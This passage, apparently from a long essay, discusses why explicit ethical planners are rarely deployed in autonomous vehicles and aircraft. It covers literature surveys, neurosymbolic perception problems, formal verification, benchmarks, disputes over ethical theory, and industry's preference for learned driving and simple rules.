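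Ethical rules also require more of the detector. A collision monitor can treat every solid object as an obstacle, but a car applying Germany's rule has to distinguish people from animals and things, and a rule about children requires it to distinguish them from adults. The applicant needs evidence about errors in each distinction, so the easiest system to approve is often one that makes few ethical distinctions.

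An authority could require manufacturers to prove that personal characteristics do not affect a choice between lives. A company with an explicit planner could show that the planner never receives those characteristics when making such a choice. A company with an end-to-end network would have to compare the network's behavior across many pairs of scenes, and could still miss a pair in which a person's age changed the path.

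## Surveys of the field and researchers' own explanations

Few machine ethics projects have a vehicle to certify, so most don't yet face the problem of certification. Surveys give a rough idea of how much work exists and how researchers have tested it. Researchers disagree about what is holding the work back. Some point to perception, others to a shortage of logicians, a lack of common tests or unresolved ethical questions. Some engineers doubt that vehicles need an ethical planner at all.

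### Forty-eight ethical machines

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched eight databases for papers that combined the word "implementation" with a term such as "machine ethics" or "robot ethics". The searches returned 706 results, probably with many duplicates, and the researchers kept 37. Following up related work brought the total to 49 papers, which describe 48 ethical machines.

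Some of the 48 systems may never have been built, because a publication qualified if its authors had either built a system or described one in enough detail for somebody else to build it.

The selection may also have missed existing systems, because Tolmeijer and colleagues included only papers whose main focus was ethical behavior. Such a search would be unlikely to find Autoware's crosswalk module, even though it enforces a duty to pedestrians. The number 48 therefore describes a research field, not how much ethical behavior engineers have built into vehicles.

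The review sorts the ways of evaluating a machine into four groups.

| Group | How researchers judge the machine |
|---|---|
| Test | They compare its decisions with the views of experts or non-experts, or with the law |
| Proof | They use a model checker or a logical proof |
| Informal | They work through example scenarios or check that the results look plausible |
| None | They do not evaluate it |

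A machine can do well in any of these groups without receiving sensor data. Dennis and colleagues, for example, evaluated the Ethan agent with example scenarios and a model checker, using facts they supplied themselves.

### What experts in formal methods think

The proofs about ethical planners belong to formal methods, the use of mathematics to specify, develop and check software and hardware. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol (2020) invited 170 prominent experts to answer 30 questions, nine of them about industry. They received 130 responses, including three from winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science.

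The first question was whether one can design trustworthy systems without formal methods. About 62 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", and 38 percent answered "probably" or "definitely". The 38 percent is more than one might expect from respondents who had made their names in formal methods. Part of the split comes from the wording. Judging by the comments, some experts who said yes were thinking of simple systems, while some who said no were thinking of complex ones.

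In their introduction, Garavel and colleagues write that the field is at a turning point. They say companies are moving engineers with this expertise to other work, especially artificial intelligence, and many universities are cutting back their courses. These are their own observations, not survey results.

They also cite an earlier survey of 31 people in nine aerospace organizations, which found that the main barriers to formal methods came from education, software tools and the industrial environment. *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* appears to present the same interviews. Eighteen of the 31 respondents said their organization had increased its use of formal methods over the previous five years, eight saw no change, two saw a decrease and three were unsure. These organizations were apparently not turning away from logic, but they could have increased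 their use of formal methods to check ordinary control software without writing down any ethical rules.

### Pedestrians that count as red lights

Reviews of neurosymbolic systems cover a larger and more recent literature. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups work since 2017 into rule mining, rule enforcement and program synthesis, and examines why the available benchmarks make fair comparisons difficult. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (2025), in a version updated to March 2026, found 189 papers in that field alone. Combining neural networks with symbolic methods is therefore no longer unusual. However, programs that detect intrusions or malware work on data that is digital from the start, and don't have to establish from a camera image whether a person is on a runway.

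Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, summarize discussions at a French workshop and do not claim to survey the field. They name two main challenges. One is ensuring that a symbol has the same meaning in the network as it does for the people who write the rules. The other is the amount of computation required.

Their example of the first challenge is a car that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. If engineers train its network only on whether the car should have stopped, the network can learn to classify every pedestrian as a red light, and no training example will reveal the mistake. The mistake shows up when engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

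| What is ahead | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Emergency vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | red light | stops, correctly | may drive on, correctly |
| Pedestrian | red light | stops, correctly | may drive on, wrongly |
| Nothing | nothing | drives on, correctly | drives on, correctly |

A model checker would find no errors in the emergency vehicle's rules. One remedy is to train the network on separate labels for each concept, but someone has to supply those labels. Detectors like Autoware's learn from labeled pedestrians, so this shortcut is less of a risk for them than for systems that learn their symbols from the final decision alone.

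Calculating an exact probability from many uncertain facts can take too long, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts. An exact value is not always needed, however. Marra and colleagues describe methods that keep narrowing the range between an upper and a lower bound on the probability, and that can stop whenever time runs out. In the runway example, the aircraft should turn left if the probability of a person on the right is above 0.001. If the program has narrowed that probability to between 0.1 and 0.4, it can already choose the left turn, because the whole range is above 0.001.

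### Missing facts about the scene

Bringsjord and colleagues call the lack of work joining automated reasoning to perception a "lacuna". Bringsjord writes that he can count such systems on one hand, but he includes only those that handle the full range of human-level mental operators, such as belief and intention, and model attention and perception in line with current cognitive science. Kimbrell and colleagues' traffic light program connects neural networks to a logic program but would not meet this standard. Bringsjord's remark is therefore best read as an admission about one ambitious kind of logic-based AI rather than a count of every attempt.

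Dennis had come to a similar view in 2018, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, written with Slavkovik. They discuss the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a program that vetoes the use of lethal force if it would break a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled. Arkin and his colleagues stated openly that they were assuming a major capability, that the machine can tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of war. According to Dennis and Slavkovik, other researchers in the field also assume that detailed and sometimes subtle information about the scene is available, but seldom say so. Dennis and Slavkovik call for research on "ethical situation awareness", which would supply that information.

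They also report that researchers used a model checker to calculate the probability that the robot in Winfield's experiments would rescue a "human" from the hole. The results differed greatly from those of the physical experiments, largely because the simulated grid was so unlike the real environment.

*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023) is a joint position by Nallur, Dennis and other researchers who disagree about much else. They agree that many applications should use formal ethical reasoning and that it is often hard to tell when a principle applies in a concrete situation. They therefore consider testing, consultation with the people affected and monitoring after deployment essential for now.

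Better cameras would solve only part of this problem. Nallur gives the example of a robot with a video link that lets caregivers be present with an elderly person remotely. Even if the robot easily recognized a bedroom and the person in it, it would still have to determine whether the caregiver's need to look in outweighs the person's expectation of privacy. Nallur found that medical experts and caregivers decide this based on the particulars of each case.

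Perception can't fully explain why ethical planners haven't been deployed. If it did, the companies with the best perception should have adopted them first. Waymo and Aurora both have software that outputs readable facts about the scene, but neither describes an ethical planner.

### A shortage of logicians

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu see fewer technical obstacles than their two co-authors. They hold that artificial moral agents already exist, and they present this as a theorem. It rests on three definitions:

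- An artificial agent is anything that maps percepts to actions.
- An agent is a moral agent if it can carry out the Rensselaer group's Four Steps, from choosing an ethical theory to building it into the machine.
- An agent has free will if it could have acted differently in the relevant sense, even if its program determined what it did.

Dennis and Nallur accept that the conclusion follows from these definitions but doubt that the definitions capture what most people mean by a moral agent. The theorem also has little bearing on deployment, because a program can satisfy all three definitions in a laboratory.

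Bringsjord and Govindarajulu imagine a freight yard whose robots follow the doctrine of double effect. One robot perceives a runaway train that will destroy five robots unless the first robot diverts the train toward one. The two researchers consider such a system feasible today and see no reason, apart from money and talent, why governments should not require them from AI companies that transport goods and people. But the example skips the difficult part by assuming that the robot has already perceived the train, the switch and the robots in danger.

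The Rensselaer group had made the argument about talent at length in 2016, when it urged carmakers to hire computational logicians. The argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligent car has to be creative, which here means solving problems by using objects in ways that nobody planned. Bringsjord once got down an icy hill by steering into the curb and snowbank about every 15 feet, using them as a brake.
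2. A creative car is autonomous, because its designers cannot predict its solutions.
3. Such a car is also powerful, since its actions can do great good or great harm.
4. Its makers therefore need verified software, reasoning that people can inspect, justifications in ordinary language and ethical control in the operating system. Only logicians can provide these.

The first step is the easiest to reject. A robotaxi that stops at the top of an icy hill and asks for help is not creative, but many passengers would prefer it to one that improvises. If a company can do without this kind of creativity, the argument gives it no reason to hire anyone. Hiring a logician would not improve the car's perception either.

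The group conceded from the start that a company could build and sell self-driving cars without logicians, and argued only that doing so would be unwise. It also acknowledged that its proposals would threaten carmakers' budgets and business models, because carmakers would have to rewrite their lowest-level software from scratch. That cost explains the lack of interest more convincingly than ignorance of logic does.

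Some technology companies do employ people with these skills. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, has a member of the Automated Reasoning Group at Amazon Web Services and an employee of ASML, which makes machines for producing computer chips, among its authors. If universities continue to cut their courses in formal methods, companies may find it harder to hire such people.

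### Errors in ethical knowledge and the lack of benchmarks

In the joint paper, Dennis stresses what she calls ethical knowledge engineering, which means writing down the facts and values that an ethical program needs. She cites as evidence the smart home whose program forbade an evacuation. A vehicle's program would need many more facts and values, including the harm from braking sharply and crossing a center line.

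She also points out that the field has only small, improvised collections of test cases. Nallur and colleagues note that researchers have applied different techniques to very different scenarios. There are so few shared problems with accepted solutions that nobody can establish which technique is best. Driving research is better placed because researchers can test different programs on shared recordings such as KITTI.

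Tolmeijer and colleagues explain why it is hard to create a test for ethics like those used for image recognition. Whether a picture shows a giraffe is a matter of fact, so a labeled picture can serve as a test. People do not agree to the same extent on what is morally permissible, or even on how to choose the standard.

This objection is strong for trolley problems and much weaker for ordinary traffic. Almost everyone agrees that a car should wait for a school bus that is letting children off, and that it should not move while a person may be underneath it. Researchers could start a benchmark with hundreds of such cases. They would have to include sensor data, because planners that have never been connected to a camera could score well on written descriptions alone.

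The US defense research agency DARPA has funded work on both halves of the problem. Its ASIMOV program aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. Its ANSR program funds systems that combine neural learning with symbolic reasoning and come with evidence of their reliability. These goals don't show that either program has closed the gap. Showing that would require a test in which a system gets its facts from sensors and is scored on the ethical quality of its decisions.

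### Unsettled ethics

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu formalized several ethical theories and concluded that any two of the main ones contradict each other, so a program cannot simply adopt two together. They are working on the problem but say they have no solution to recommend yet. Nallur objects that the Four Steps begin with the choice of a theory, although more than one principle may apply to any real problem. He would let the machine consult the recorded preferences of the people affected and sometimes break a rule for their benefit, as people do.

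Even a single ethical theory can be unusable in a vehicle. Act utilitarianism requires every agent to choose whatever action produces the most good. The Rensselaer group argues that a car following it would constantly choose other actions over taking its passenger to work because they would do more good, particularly if it could coordinate with millions of other cars. Kolker and colleagues' budget for moral sacrifices is one way to prevent this.

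A vehicle arguably does not need a complete ethical theory. German law gives human life priority without choosing between Kantian and utilitarian ethics, and traffic law settles most questions about right of way. Carmakers already make ethical trade-offs when they choose cost weights and training data, even though philosophers disagree. That disagreement may discourage them from writing the trade-offs down as rules, since a written rule is easier to criticize than a weight.

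### Designing vehicles that do not have to choose

Luuk van Dijk, who founded the Swiss company Daedalean, told the aviation magazine Flying that designers should not build an aircraft that has to choose "who to kill" every time it lands. He said human pilots rarely get to weigh two bad options calmly either. A machine has the advantage of being able to keep an emergency plan ready. In flight, it can learn to avoid everything it detects except a confirmed landing site.

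A practical advantage of the rule to avoid everything is that the aircraft does not need to know whether an obstacle is a person, a dog or a rock. The rule works as long as there is free space somewhere, but it gives no answer in the runway example, where every route is obstructed. Planning ahead makes such situations rarer but does not eliminate them. Van Dijk regards driving as much harder and says that choices between obstructed routes arise more naturally on the road.

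The same article gives an example from Michael Fisher of a damaged aircraft that can land in a parking lot beside a school, in a field full of animals or on an empty road. The aircraft ranks human life above animal life, and animal life above property, so it picks the road. The ranking is simple, but the aircraft also has to establish that the road is empty and will stay empty until it lands. The article mentions that a school bus might appear.

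Wisk, an air taxi company backed by Boeing, plans to use rules without an ethical planner. Its head of autonomy, Jonathan Lovegren, told Flying magazine that the first aircraft will follow deterministic rules, much like an airliner's autopilot, and that a person on the ground will monitor each flight. This suggests that a company can favor written rules and still see no need for software that reasons about ethics.

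Some work in machine ethics supports this position. The philosopher James Moor distinguished implicit ethical agents, such as an autopilot whose designers made it safe, from explicit ones, which have ethical premises in their programs. Dennis and Slavkovik consider implicit agents clearly preferable where possible, because developers can evaluate the moral choices while building the machine. They recommend explicit reasoning only where the surroundings are too complex or unpredictable for developers to do this.

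The disagreement is then about whether streets are too unpredictable. Companies reduce this unpredictability by limiting where their vehicles operate and employing remote assistants. But Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a conflict between two duties can still surprise the engineers who programmed both.

### The cost of rules and the success of learning

Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a strict rule has to include all of its exceptions, which can make it extremely long. A ban on crossing a solid line needs exceptions for passing a cyclist, for an ambulance, for a blocked lane and for a police officer's signal. Defeasible logic, which Waldner and colleagues used in their experiment, lets programmers add each exception separately. Censi and colleagues estimate that a whole jurisdiction would need about 200 rules, which also suggests that writing them is manageable. Perception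 probably takes more work, because every exception adds another fact that the vehicle has to detect.

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, defend symbolic methods but admit that they process large amounts of unstructured data inefficiently and require people to maintain their knowledge bases. They propose a hybrid in which people write explicit ethical goals and neural networks handle many of the remaining tasks. In their view, purely learned driving systems adapt poorly to new situations, cannot provide explanations for their decisions, and leave people without meaningful control.

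Their main example is GAIA-1, a network that the British company Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. But GAIA-1 generates video of how a scene might continue, so it is weak evidence about how a driving network makes decisions. The claim about new situations is also less convincing now that Waymo uses a vision-language model for unusual scenes. The objections about explanation and control are stronger, because the written reasons and the driving paths that NVIDIA's models produce are only loosely connected.

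The record of learned driving gives companies a strong reason not to change their approach. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars already have far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. An ethical planner would have to prevent some of the remaining harm, or distribute risk more fairly, without causing new errors. Nobody has published a road test that measures whether one can do this.

University researchers are poorly placed to test a planner with neural perception in traffic. Marra and colleagues advise academics to develop foundational ideas and use demanding applications as test cases, because in most cases they cannot match the data and computing power of private companies. A small group can prove a theorem about a planner on an ordinary computer and publish it, but it would need a vehicle, a large set of labeled recordings and a safety driver to run the traffic test.
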